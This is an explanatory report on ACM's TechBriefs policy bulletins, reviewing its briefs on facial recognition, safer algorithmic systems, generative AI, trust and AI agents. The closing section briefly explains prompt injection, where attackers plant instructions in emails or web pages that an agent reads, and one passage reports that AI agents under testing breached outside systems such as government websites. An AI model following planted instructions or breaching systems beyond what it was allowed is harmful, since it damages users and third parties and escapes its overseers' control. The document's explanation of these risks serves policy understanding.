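# The ACM TechBriefs on artificial intelligence and algorithmic systems

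## What the TechBriefs are and how they are made

The ACM TechBriefs are bulletins of about four pages that each explain one technology and its policy consequences to lawmakers, officials and their staff. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and professionals, has published them since 2021. They cover subjects such as climate change and election audits, and several are about artificial intelligence.

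### ACM's policy bodies

ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries in 2019, according to Dataversity's *World’s Largest Computing Society Forms Global Technology Policy Council*. That September, ACM created the Technology Policy Council (TPC) to set its global policy agenda and placed two existing committees under it. The US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) deals with Congress, the administration and the courts. The Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC) does similar work with policymakers in Europe.

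Both committees can take policy positions. The USTPC has explicit authority to do so, as its then chair Larry Medsker noted in its annual report (Medsker (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*). Under James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, it issued a statement, singled out by Newswise, calling for a moratorium on private and governmental use of facial recognition. The European committee works more closely with legislative text. It sent the European Commission a set of amendments meant to make the EU's AI Act cover the energy and water that AI systems consume, according to a news item in ACM's *View on Demand*.

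Papers like these help most when the reader already understands the technology, and ACM's leaders thought that many readers did not. "Policy is often made by people who don't understand the technology," Hendler told Newswise, and he described the council's mission as supplying the technical background. ACM also wanted something less tied to one jurisdiction. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, argued in iTWire's *ACM forms global technology policy council* (2019) that problems such as data breaches and algorithmic bias cross national borders. One of the new council's first projects was a series of bulletins on emerging technologies. ACM planned to publish an issue every two months, but the first came out two years later.

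### Purpose and audience

ACM says the main goal of the TechBriefs is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies", and it has barely changed its description of the series since the launch. The TechBriefs Committee, the unit of the TPC that produces the series, gives the fullest account of this goal in its annual report for the year to June 2024 (ACM, 2024). The committee names policymakers as the primary audience and the media, computing professionals and the general public as secondary audiences. The media matter partly because policymakers and their staffs rely on them. The committee also says it aims to establish ACM and its experts as authoritative and apolitical sources on technology policy.

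The promise to inform rules out advocating *specific* policies, but people involved in the briefs have urged general ones from the start. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, lead author of the first issue, called for "coordinated, clear and enforceable governmental policies and law" to cut computing's carbon emissions, as reported in Digital IT News' *TechBrief on Computing and Carbon Emissions Released By ACM TPC*. In the release for the 2024 issue on data privacy (ACM (2024)), the committee's chair, Stuart Shapiro, called on lawmakers to mandate transparent data processing that accounts for cumulative privacy risks. By February 2025, the argument for policy appeared in a title, when ACM (2025) named its issue on technology-enabled abuse "Technology Policy Can Curb Domestic Violence, Human Trafficking, and Crimes Against Children". The accompanying press advisory was ACM's *Computing Leaders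 Propose Measures to Combat Tech-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence, Human Trafficking* (2025).

These are recommendations in the ordinary sense, but they differ from the regional committees' papers mainly in being less specific. The privacy brief recommends that the law count cumulative risk but leaves legislators to work out how to write that law. The 2025 issue on accessibility is more specific. It proposes basing legal requirements on international standards, such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, but does not propose amendments to a named act.

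### The parts of an issue

Every TechBrief has the same structure. It begins with a statement of the problem, usually one sentence long. ACM lists the other parts as an overview of the main policy implications, key statistics, a narrative introduction for the public and a set of conclusions.

In the first issue, for example, on computing and climate change, the stated problem is that computing can help to mitigate climate change but must first stop contributing to it. ACM summarises the policy implications on the series' web page. Governments need complete measurements of the sector's emissions to know whether it is meeting its targets. Efficiency gains must come with deep cuts in energy demand. Emissions will not fall without clear and enforceable rules.

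The statistics appear under the heading "By the Numbers" and show the scale of a problem to someone who may read nothing else. In this section, the issue on climate reported that most analysts attributed between 1.8% and 3.9% of global carbon emissions to information and communication technology, a share comparable to that of aviation. It also reported that the computing resources AI applications needed had grown an estimated 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

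The explanatory text then covers what makes the numbers hard to interpret. In this case, computing is part of other industries, so its footprint is difficult to separate from theirs, and many estimates leave out cryptocurrency and embedded devices. Efficiency gains can also have a rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology saves energy at first, but people then use the technology more. The brief therefore warned policymakers that efficiency alone would probably not reduce the sector's emissions.

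The briefs' short format limits what the committee can change. Public relations firms competing for ACM's business suggested making the briefs more dynamic and visually appealing. The committee welcomed the advice, but ACM reports that many of the ideas conflicted with the briefs' "fundamental brevity", because every graphic takes space from text that is already short. The committee was more open to replacing the "By the Numbers" section with an informative graphic where one suits the subject, and to giving each issue an illustrated online cover.

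### From topic to publication

The committee handles each issue as a separate project. It gets some of its ideas from a survey of topics, which it now runs every two years. It also looks for what ACM calls "topic-author combinations", which suggests that a subject needs a willing expert before it can become an issue.

The writers have other jobs. Knowles was a senior lecturer when the climate issue appeared, and Micah Altman, co-author of the privacy issue, is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The writers follow detailed written guidance because the committee wants the issues to be consistent in structure and style. A contract editor helps them early in the drafting, a step the committee introduced to reduce the work for its members and ACM's policy director. The committee judged this change a success. Layout specialists lay out the finished text.

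The committee decides by consensus. Outside experts may read a draft, as Stephen Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, did for the privacy issue. That issue also drew on research with ten further collaborators. The process the committee describes is closer to careful editing by a board than to a journal's anonymous peer review, so anyone relying on a figure in a brief would do well to check it against the research it came from.

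The target is four issues a year. ACM came close between late 2021 and mid-July 2024, publishing about one every three months. The eleventh, the spring 2024 issue, came out at the end of that period. The pace then dropped to roughly one issue every five months, possibly in part because of staff changes. Adam Eisgrau, the policy director who had shared the editing, had left by the time of the 2024 report, and ACM later appointed Tom Romanoff to the post. The committee also changed its chair twice in about a year.

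### The committee

Michael Zimmer, then at Marquette University, was chair when ACM announced the series in 2019. Stuart Shapiro, a privacy engineer at the MITRE Corporation, was chair from 2020 to 2024, according to ACM, so the first eleven issues all appeared during his term. ACM lists Jody Westby as chair for 2024–2025. The current chair is Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist and former technology journalist, who dates his term from 2025 (Garfinkel, in *Curriculum Vitae*). Shapiro, Westby and Garfinkel had all held office in ACM's US committee before chairing the series, which is meant for a global audience.

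In 2023–24 the committee had eight voting members:

- Stuart Shapiro, chair
- Michel Beaudouin-Lafon, vice chair of the TPC
- Bran Knowles and Andrew McGettrick, from the European committee
- Larry Medsker, John Murray and Kashyap Tumkur, from the US committee
- Moshe Vardi of Rice University, as specialist in editing and publication

Hendler, by then chair of the TPC, served with them ex officio, as did Eisgrau and Bruce Shriver, ACM's marketing and communications manager. Some members also write TechBriefs; Knowles, for example, had led the writing of the first issue.

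All eight voting members came from the United States or Europe. In the annual report, ACM acknowledged that the committee's membership "trends older, Western, academic, male, and white". The committee wanted more variety in all these respects but made geography a high priority because it aims at readers everywhere. It also reported varying success in making the content of the briefs more international. The lack of variety matters more for a committee that works by consensus than for one that votes, because people with similar careers agree easily, and objections that none of them would think of never reach the draft.

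To remedy this, the committee planned to increase turnover. Members had served without fixed terms, so it would introduce them the following year and recruit more people. Fixed terms do seem to have been introduced, since ACM lists Medsker's current term as 2024–2026. But he has been on the committee since 2020, so the new terms did not by themselves bring in new people. There are some signs of broader authorship. Experts from the United States and Europe wrote the accessibility issue together, according to Knowledgespeak's *ACM policy council calls for global baseline in accessibility standards*, but those are still the same two regions.

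### The issues so far

The table lists the series to date. Author names for issues 5 to 8 come from *ACM TechBriefs*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, and ACM's releases name Knowles and Altman. A dash in the last column means that ACM presents the issue as the council's work and names no authors on the series page or in its short announcements. Those announcements identify the issues after the eleventh by title, not number.

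| No. | Date | Subject | About AI? | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2021 | Computing and climate change | No | Bran Knowles (lead) |
| 2 | 2022 | Facial recognition | Yes | – |
| 3 | 2022 | Smart cities | No | – |
| 4 | 2022 | Quantum computing and simulation | No | – |
| 5 | 2022 | Election security: risk-limiting audits | No | Matthew Bernhard, Dan S. Wallach |
| 6 | Early 2023 | Safer algorithmic systems | Yes | Ben Shneiderman |
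| 7 | 2023 | The data trust deficit | Partly | Helen Kennedy |
| 8 | Summer 2023 | Generative AI | Yes | David Leslie, Francesca Rossi |
| 9 | Autumn 2023 | Trusted AI | Yes | – |
| 10 | Winter 2024 | Automated vehicles | Partly | – |
| 11 | July 2024 | Data privacy protection | No | Micah Altman (co-author) |
| – | February 2025 | Technology-enabled abuse | No | – |
| – | Early 2025 | Accessibility | No | – |
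| – | October 2025 | Government digital transformation | Partly | – |
| – | June 2026 | Agentic AI | Yes | – |
| – | 2025–26 | Whether governments should buy or build AI | Yes | – |

The brief on buying or building AI condenses a longer TPC white paper, which readers can consult for technical detail that does not fit in the brief's four pages.

Some of the issues marked "No" or "Partly" also touch on AI. The climate brief counted AI's energy use, and Altman named generative AI among the technologies that have made older methods of protecting privacy obsolete. In the issue on government services, ACM (2025) stressed transparency and accountability "especially for AI-related deployments".

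ACM's lists of planned subjects have been a fair guide to later issues, with some conspicuous gaps. At the launch in November 2021, ACM named facial recognition, election security, smart cities and encryption as candidates. It published issues on the first three within about a year but has not published one devoted to encryption. It listed media disinformation in August 2022 and again in July 2024, but has not published an issue on that either. In October 2025 ACM was considering explainable AI (methods for showing why a system produced a given output) and automatic speech recognition. In June 2026 it instead published an issue on AI agents, which had not been among its examples in October.

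## The first AI briefs: facial recognition and safer algorithmic systems, 2022 to early 2023

ACM's first TechBrief on an AI technology, published in February 2022, covered facial recognition. Its lead author was Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. A brief on making algorithmic systems in general safer followed a year later. Reading the two together helps, because much of the harm from facial recognition comes from how organisations use it, and the later brief is largely about organisations.

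### How facial recognition works

A recognition algorithm has three parts, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in an image. A feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats any score above it as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people, but the system then misses more matches between images of the same person.

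People use these algorithms for two jobs. One-to-one verification compares a new image with a single stored image to check a claim of identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or walks through a passport gate. One-to-many identification compares the new image with every face in a database to find out who the person is. A false match in verification may let an impostor in, while a false match in a police search can lead officers to someone who has nothing to do with the case.

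### The facial recognition brief and its critics

Kroll's brief describes facial recognition as having "fundamental limitations" and as too untrustworthy in many high-stakes uses to replace identification by a human, according to *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. The brief says that systems "should be considered biased absent evidence to the contrary". Its discussion of privacy covers the use of the technology in public places and the origin of the photographs that developers train on. It also advises suspicion of any claim that software can read non-visual information from a face.

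The part on governance reviews the measures governments have taken to control the technology. It reports that over 80 million Americans, about a quarter of the population, were living under bans or heavy restrictions on its use.

Biometric Update thought most of this uncontroversial but objected to one passage. The brief states that companies and governments had increasingly decided that the only responsible choice was not to use facial recognition. Its evidence is a map from Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against the technology. Yet the brief reports earlier that government use and the overall market were growing, and it does not address the conflict. This criticism is fair. Both trends can be real, since a city can ban police use while airports and phone makers expand theirs, but the brief should have included a sentence explaining this to legislators.

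### Why high accuracy is not enough

The brief also makes the more technical claim that high measured accuracy does not make a particular use trustworthy. As a hypothetical example, suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. On a phone, where each attempt is one comparison, a stranger gets in once in 100,000 tries, which is good enough for most purposes. If the police search a database of a million faces for someone who is not in it, they can expect 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches, so about ten innocent people become suspects even though the algorithm is just as accurate as it was on the phone.

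A careful operator would raise the threshold for a search of that size, and the best current algorithms still work well at a very high one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that a leading system searching 1.6 million mugshots produced a false match in about one search in 300 and missed a true match about one time in 2,000. That is one false match in roughly 500 million comparisons, so the illustration is much too pessimistic for a top algorithm working with clean mugshots.

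Police investigators, however, usually set no threshold, according to the National Academies. The system returns the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer has to reject all the wrong ones. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

This supports the brief's claim about accuracy but weakens its use of human identification as the benchmark. In a test the National Academies describe, people had three months to judge 20 pairs of good frontal photographs. Only 7 of 57 forensic examiners judged every pair correctly, and none of the 31 students did. The Federation of American Scientists cites work indicating that current algorithms are more accurate than the typical person, and that adding a weaker human judgement can make the result worse. A legislator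 who took the brief as advice to keep a human in the loop would have chosen a weak safeguard.

Christopher Gatlin's case shows how both can fail. Police in the United States arrested him for a brutal assault after an algorithm returned him as a possible match for a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. They then steered the victim towards identifying him. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he did not commit. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the country, mostly of Black people.

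### The industry's case

Biometric Update covered the brief alongside a letter from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The association's chief executive, Don Erickson, argued that sound policy could earn public trust in the technology for policing and border control. The association argued that organisations could avoid biased algorithms by checking test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, before buying one. It also supported transparency, a clearly defined purpose for each use, timely deletion of data and, outside public safety, letting people opt in or out.

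Test results support the argument about NIST. NIST (2019) studied demographic effects and found that the most equitable algorithms in one-to-many searches were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that in one set of mugshot tests, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. Buyers can therefore choose much better algorithms if they read NIST's tables.

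The Security Industry Association also argues that the differences between groups are large only in relative terms. An example in its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* has a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and the association stresses that 0.1% is still very low. That may be true for unlocking a phone, but in a search of a million faces, 0.1% per comparison means about 1,000 false matches, against 100 at the white men's rate. A sensible operator would use a higher threshold for such a search, but raising the threshold does not by itself close the gap between the groups.

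### Accuracy, bias and rules since 2022

Accuracy has kept improving. The National Academies reported that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. In March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system at comparing pairs of mugshots missed one true match in 500 when its threshold was set to allow one false match in a million. It missed about one in 30 when searching a database of visa photographs with images from a kiosk camera. Surveillance images are harder still to match, and nobody has a large labelled collection of them to test on.

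These gains reach only operators who buy new software. Slides by Patrick Grother of NIST list the use of legacy algorithms as a risk. The Congressional Research Service report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) cites a study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security in 2025, in which some systems that relied on older, non-proprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones in certain realistic tests.

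Facial recognition error rates differ much more between demographic groups for false matches than for missed matches. NIST's summary measure divides the error rate of the worst-affected group by the geometric mean across all groups, so 1 means parity. In 2022, almost all the results for missed matches were between 1 and 2, while those for false matches ranged from just over 6 to over 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Large differences between groups remained in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists found that, among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

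These ratios warrant caution because country of origin is an imperfect proxy for race, small groups give noisy estimates, and cameras and labelling errors may differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the federation that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Even so, Kroll's presumption of bias has held up well for false matches, the errors that put innocent people under suspicion, though it always described missed matches less accurately.

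The brief's suggestion that users were abandoning facial recognition has proved less accurate. An estimated 131 million Americans now use it every day, mainly for tasks such as unlocking phones. A federal rule that took effect in December 2025 expanded its use to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country, according to the Congressional Research Service. Immigration officers have reportedly been using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to run one-to-many searches on people they meet.

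Regulation varies by city and state. Portland and Boston have strict limits, and Oregon and New Hampshire prohibit using facial recognition with police body cameras. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for some uses, such as continuous surveillance. At least 18 states have considered bills on police use in the past five years. In Congress, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would require annual NIST testing of the systems that police use, but it was still a proposal in May 2026. Bills before Congress define the technology differently, and a broad enough ban could cover ordinary phones. Definitions also matter for the figure of 80 million, which depends heavily on what counts as a heavy restriction.

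### Informing and advocating

In June 2020, the USTPC called for a moratorium on uses of facial recognition "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial" to established human and legal rights (ACM (2020)). Hendler, then the committee's chair, said that the technology had many benign uses but was not reliably unbiased enough when lives, livelihoods or liberty were at stake, and that it was "time to take a pause". VentureBeat's headline, *ACM calls for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition*, left out the condition about rights.

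The committee also proposed conditions for using any system. Operators should understand a system's biases before using it for decisions that can seriously affect people's rights. They should break down error rates by sex, race and other relevant features, and tell the public where the system is running. The organisation that deploys a system should be fully accountable in law for the harm it causes, according to AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020).

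ACM said that the 2022 brief complemented this statement, and the chair of its Technology Policy Council said that the technology must be regulated. That fits awkwardly with a series meant to inform. The brief's explanation of accuracy is sound, though, and later tests bear out most of its position on bias. But presuming a system biased until someone shows otherwise puts the burden of proof on the seller, which is a policy choice, even if the evidence makes it a reasonable one. The sentence about responsible users giving up the technology goes further by presenting a campaign's conclusion as a trend. Overall, the brief's explanation is accurate, but the people who wrote it had largely made up their minds.

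### The safer algorithmic systems brief

The second AI brief begins with a more modest idea. Perfectly safe algorithmic systems are not possible, but safer ones are (ACM (2023)). The lead author was Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Maryland. He uses "algorithmic system" broadly, to include the people, organisations and management structures around the software as well as the software itself. The brief has three conclusions:

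- Safer systems need research on human-centred and technical methods of developing software, on better testing, audit trails and monitoring, and on training and governance.
- Organisations need a safety culture, which takes leadership from management, attention in hiring and training, safety-related practices and continuous effort.
- Governments and organisations need both internal and independent oversight.

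Shneiderman's model is civil aviation, which most people accept as safe even though it still has risks. "That's what we want for AI," he said in VentureBeat's *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must*. He described the brief as part of a shift from discussing AI ethics to deciding what to do in practice, and he thought safety efforts should increase with the stakes.

The brief also draws on two cybersecurity methods, red-team tests and bug bounties. In a red-team test, experts try to break a system before an enemy or an accident does. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report faults. Curry (2023) suggested in *ACM Pushes For Safety Culture In Algorithm Design* that testers could use the same methods to check whether an algorithm rejects poor-quality data or declines to answer when it has too little evidence. The search that led police to Gatlin needed this kind of check.

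This brief had an easier reception than the one on facial recognition. VentureBeat and Curry mostly repeated its conclusions, as did *ACM Issues TechBrief on the Need for Safer Algorithmic Systems*, a notice on GovCDOIQ, a site for government data officers. None of them disputed anything in it, partly because hardly anyone opposes better testing or a safety culture. The difficult questions are who should oversee algorithmic systems and what powers they should have.

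### Shneiderman's plan for oversight

Shneiderman had been working on those questions for years. In November 2016 he published an opinion article in the journal *PNAS* arguing that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms required independent oversight. His slides from the following year (Shneiderman (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability*) divide oversight into three stages. Planning oversight happens before a system goes into use, much as a zoning board reviews a building plan. Continuous monitoring happens while the system runs, and his example is the Federal Reserve. Retrospective analysis happens after a failure, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. He also asks how independent an overseer should be, and whether it should have the power to subpoena evidence and enforce its recommendations.

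In 2021 Shneiderman joined a team from six countries that proposed independent audits of AI systems, according to UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021). In a Maryland Today op-ed, *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, he considered several possible overseers. A new body like the NTSB could oversee algorithms, or existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration could. Accounting firms could audit algorithms as they audit accounts, and insurers could guide technology companies as they already guide builders.

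The brief is much less definite about oversight. It calls for mechanisms both inside and outside organisations but, in ACM's summary, names no agency or powers. That suits a bulletin for readers in many countries, but it leaves out the part of Shneiderman's thinking that a legislator could most easily have turned into a bill.

### Whether safety engineering works for machine learning

Specific techniques helped make aviation safe, but it is unclear whether they suit machine learning. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) put this question to 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems at six companies. Kroll, the lead author of the facial recognition brief, was one of the researchers.

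The two techniques presented were Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In FMEA, engineers list each function of a system and the ways it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. STPA starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for cases where taking a control action wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all would be unsafe.

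The practitioners strongly agreed that both techniques would bring useful structure to their often improvised work. They also saw serious obstacles. FMEA largely leaves out the social setting in which people use a system. STPA requires a map of the whole system, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to write one down. Another said that you often cannot tell whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely, so FMEA's scoring seems rather optimistic. Several wondered how either technique could work for a large language model, which has no single defined use.

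The bigger obstacles were organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and ethics reviews were sometimes optional. A product manager said that the techniques were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. This is good evidence for the brief's emphasis on safety culture, but it also shows how much companies would have to change to follow the brief. Rismani and colleagues note that when medical device makers and car makers adopted safety engineering, regulation changed too.

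The study reports practitioners' opinions of the techniques and does not show whether the techniques work. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre and a surgical procedure as the examples, and discussed it for about ten minutes. Most came from large multinational companies and lived in North America. An earlier study of eight people, which Rismani and colleagues cite, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

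A conventional component has a specification, so an engineer can tell when it has failed. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that machine-learned models have no meaningful specification of this kind, and advises treating them as unreliable parts and designing the rest of the system to cope. This is close to Shneiderman's view, and it makes safety depend less on the model and more on the people and procedures around it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly finds that AI research and policy had yet to absorb lessons that aviation and healthcare learned decades ago. Those industries also face outside pressure to apply these lessons. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that many safety-critical systems already operate under regulators and liability rules, and that each sector has its own standards for managing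 risk.

Rite Aid's use of facial recognition is a practical test of the brief's conclusions. The American pharmacy chain used the technology from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Federal Trade Commission found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced image-quality standards or properly trained the employees who acted on its alerts. A more accurate algorithm would have fixed only some of these problems. The commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, so an existing agency did provide oversight, but only after customers had been harmed.

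NIST's testing comes earlier in the process and seems to have done some good. The vendor's chief scientist told the federation that the tests had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. But other companies have improved their overall accuracy without narrowing the relative gap. The tests are also voluntary, so some companies do not submit their algorithms.

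## Generative AI, trust and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

ACM's 2023 brief on generative AI was more urgent than its brief on safer algorithmic systems. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training. ChatGPT had brought it to the general public less than a year before the brief came out.

### Generative AI

The lead authors were David Leslie and Francesca Rossi. Leslie directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at The Alan Turing Institute and is a professor at Queen Mary University of London. Rossi is IBM's global leader for AI ethics. Their central claim is that the rapid commercialisation of generative AI creates large-scale risks for individuals, society and the planet, and that reducing them requires a rapid, internationally coordinated response. The harms they identify include misinformation, cyberattacks and environmental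 damage, according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?*, which carried ACM's announcement without adding criticism.

Leslie said many of these risks had long been familiar on a smaller scale. People could always write false news stories, for example, but generative AI lets one person produce thousands cheaply. The brief also warns that a few large companies control the infrastructure that everyone else's products depend on, which may further centralise economic power. IBM has mixed interests here because it is a large company that also competes with the market's leaders.

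Leslie and Rossi want policy to cover every stage from design to deployment. Before release, Rossi's examples include developers consulting the people a system will affect and checking their own work for bias. For systems already released, she wants guardrails, records that make their behaviour traceable, and third-party oversight. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were still testing had breached outside systems, including government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A law that applied only once a product was on sale would not have covered those tests.

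They also want rules for the whole supply chain. Suppose a ministry licenses a model from one company, trains it further on its own records and runs it in another company's data centre. If the system gives someone wrong advice about a pension, the cause could be the original training, the ministry's records or how it set up the system. The ministry can check only some of these. Even an "open-source" model may not help much. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually release the trained model without full details of its data and training. Rules that bind only the ministry would hold it responsible for choices it cannot inspect. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to businesses that build on them.

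The last conclusion is that controls should match the scope and scale of the risk, with legal liability for irresponsible practices. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and imposes extra duties such as risk testing and reporting serious incidents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold, and doubling either the parameters or the tokens would put it over.

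This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the danger of the product. A small model that screens every benefit claim in a country could do more harm than a large one that writes poems. The Act therefore also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which is closer to what Leslie and Rossi recommend.

### What governments have done

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the international response has been neither rapid nor well coordinated. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has relied on voluntary measures. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", but on the 29th he and top AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable systems. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

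In October 2026 the White House launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If he meets that deadline, the assessment will arrive more than three years after ACM called for rapid action in its brief.

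Voluntary measures can still have an effect. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But a voluntary accord leaves out the legal liability that Leslie and Rossi wanted. Some American states have tried binding rules, with uneven results. Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026).

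International coordination has so far produced more discussion than rules. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, and its co-chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council in September 2026 alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Hendrix (2026) reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres warned that week of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. The brief raises a similar concern about concentrated power.

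The brief may have been right about the urgency, and at least some of the companies it proposed regulating now agree with it. It was less helpful on how to coordinate. ACM's summary of the brief mentions no institution that should lead the effort and no rules that countries should adopt first. ACM's US committee was more specific in its principles for generative AI that year, which covered limits on use and control of personal data, according to ACM SIGAI (2023).

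### Trust

Governments regulate AI partly to reassure the public, and two other briefs question common assumptions about how to do that. The first is *The Data Trust Deficit* (2023) by Helen Kennedy, a digital society researcher at the University of Sheffield. Kennedy starts from the premise that society cannot fully benefit from data-driven systems without understanding why people distrust them.

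Kennedy points out that greater data literacy often increases distrust of these systems, and she rejects the popular explanation that people distrust them because they know too little about data. She also cites studies finding that trust varies with the context and with the institution handling the data. For instance, a patient may be happy for a hospital to analyse her scans but object to an insurer doing the same, and learning more about data would not remove that objection.

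The claim about literacy is plausible, since learning how companies combine shopping records with location data gives people a reason to worry. But people who already distrust a system may also read more about it, and a survey taken at a single moment would show the same result whichever came first. In both cases, governments have little reason to expect a data literacy campaign to raise trust.

*Trusted AI*, which ACM (2024) released that January, extends the argument by distinguishing between AI that deserves trust and AI that people actually trust. Its lead authors were Bran Knowles, who had also led the climate brief, and John T. Richards, a research scientist at IBM. Engineers have worked hard to make AI trustworthy, for example by documenting systems, explaining automated decisions and measuring fairness or resistance to attack. Researchers have run limited experiments on how such measures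 affect trust, but emerging regulations and standards have largely ignored the results, according to Knowles and Richards (2024).

The main recommendation is therefore to test whether measures meant to promote trust do so. Stuart Shapiro, then the committee's chair, noted that some companies were already developing "Trustworthy AI" badges for their products. Such badges may mean nothing to customers, even if they reassure the officials who designed them.

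The recommendation needs a qualification because, as ACM words it, the only test is whether measures promote trust. Suppose an AI system adds a short explanation to each answer, and the share of answers users accept rises from 60% to 80% for correct and wrong answers alike. The explanations pass the test, but they also lead users to believe more wrong answers. A good explanation would make people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Knowles and Richards would presumably agree, since they want trust to rest on trustworthiness.

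This brief complements Kennedy's. If ignorance does not explain public distrust of AI, officials have to ask what does, and Knowles and Richards suggest that the answer may be useful because distrust can reveal harms that developers and regulators have missed. Shapiro added that the experience of historically marginalised groups can lead them to distrust AI. For example, the people wrongfully arrested after facial recognition searches have mostly been Black, and a Black American who distrusts police use of the technology may understand it very well.

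Knowles also warned that distrust of AI could spread to the schools, hospitals and government agencies that use it. According to the brief, policymakers who want public trust must show how they are holding industry accountable. The American accord of September 2026 gives them little evidence of such accountability.

### AI agents

In June 2026 ACM published its brief on agentic AI, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks without asking its user to approve each step. An agent can browse the web, change files and send messages. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that traditional software typically follows a fixed procedure, while an agent may take a different approach each time. Agents built on language models can inherit those models' faults. If the model invents a fact, an agent may act on it, for example by booking the wrong flight, whereas a chatbot would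 only show the user a false statement.

One of the four gaps the brief finds is that no party is clearly liable when an agent causes harm. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 1,000 printers instead of ten. The supplier of the language model, the supplier of the ordering tool, the company that connected them, and the employee who typed the request can each plausibly blame someone else.

Agents are also poorly protected against malicious instructions. An agent has to read emails and web pages to do its job, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from a command it should follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in material the agent is likely to read. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, and ACM is also concerned that users often cannot see or revoke those permissions. Someone who lets an agent search her email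 for a hotel booking may not realise that it still has access a month later.

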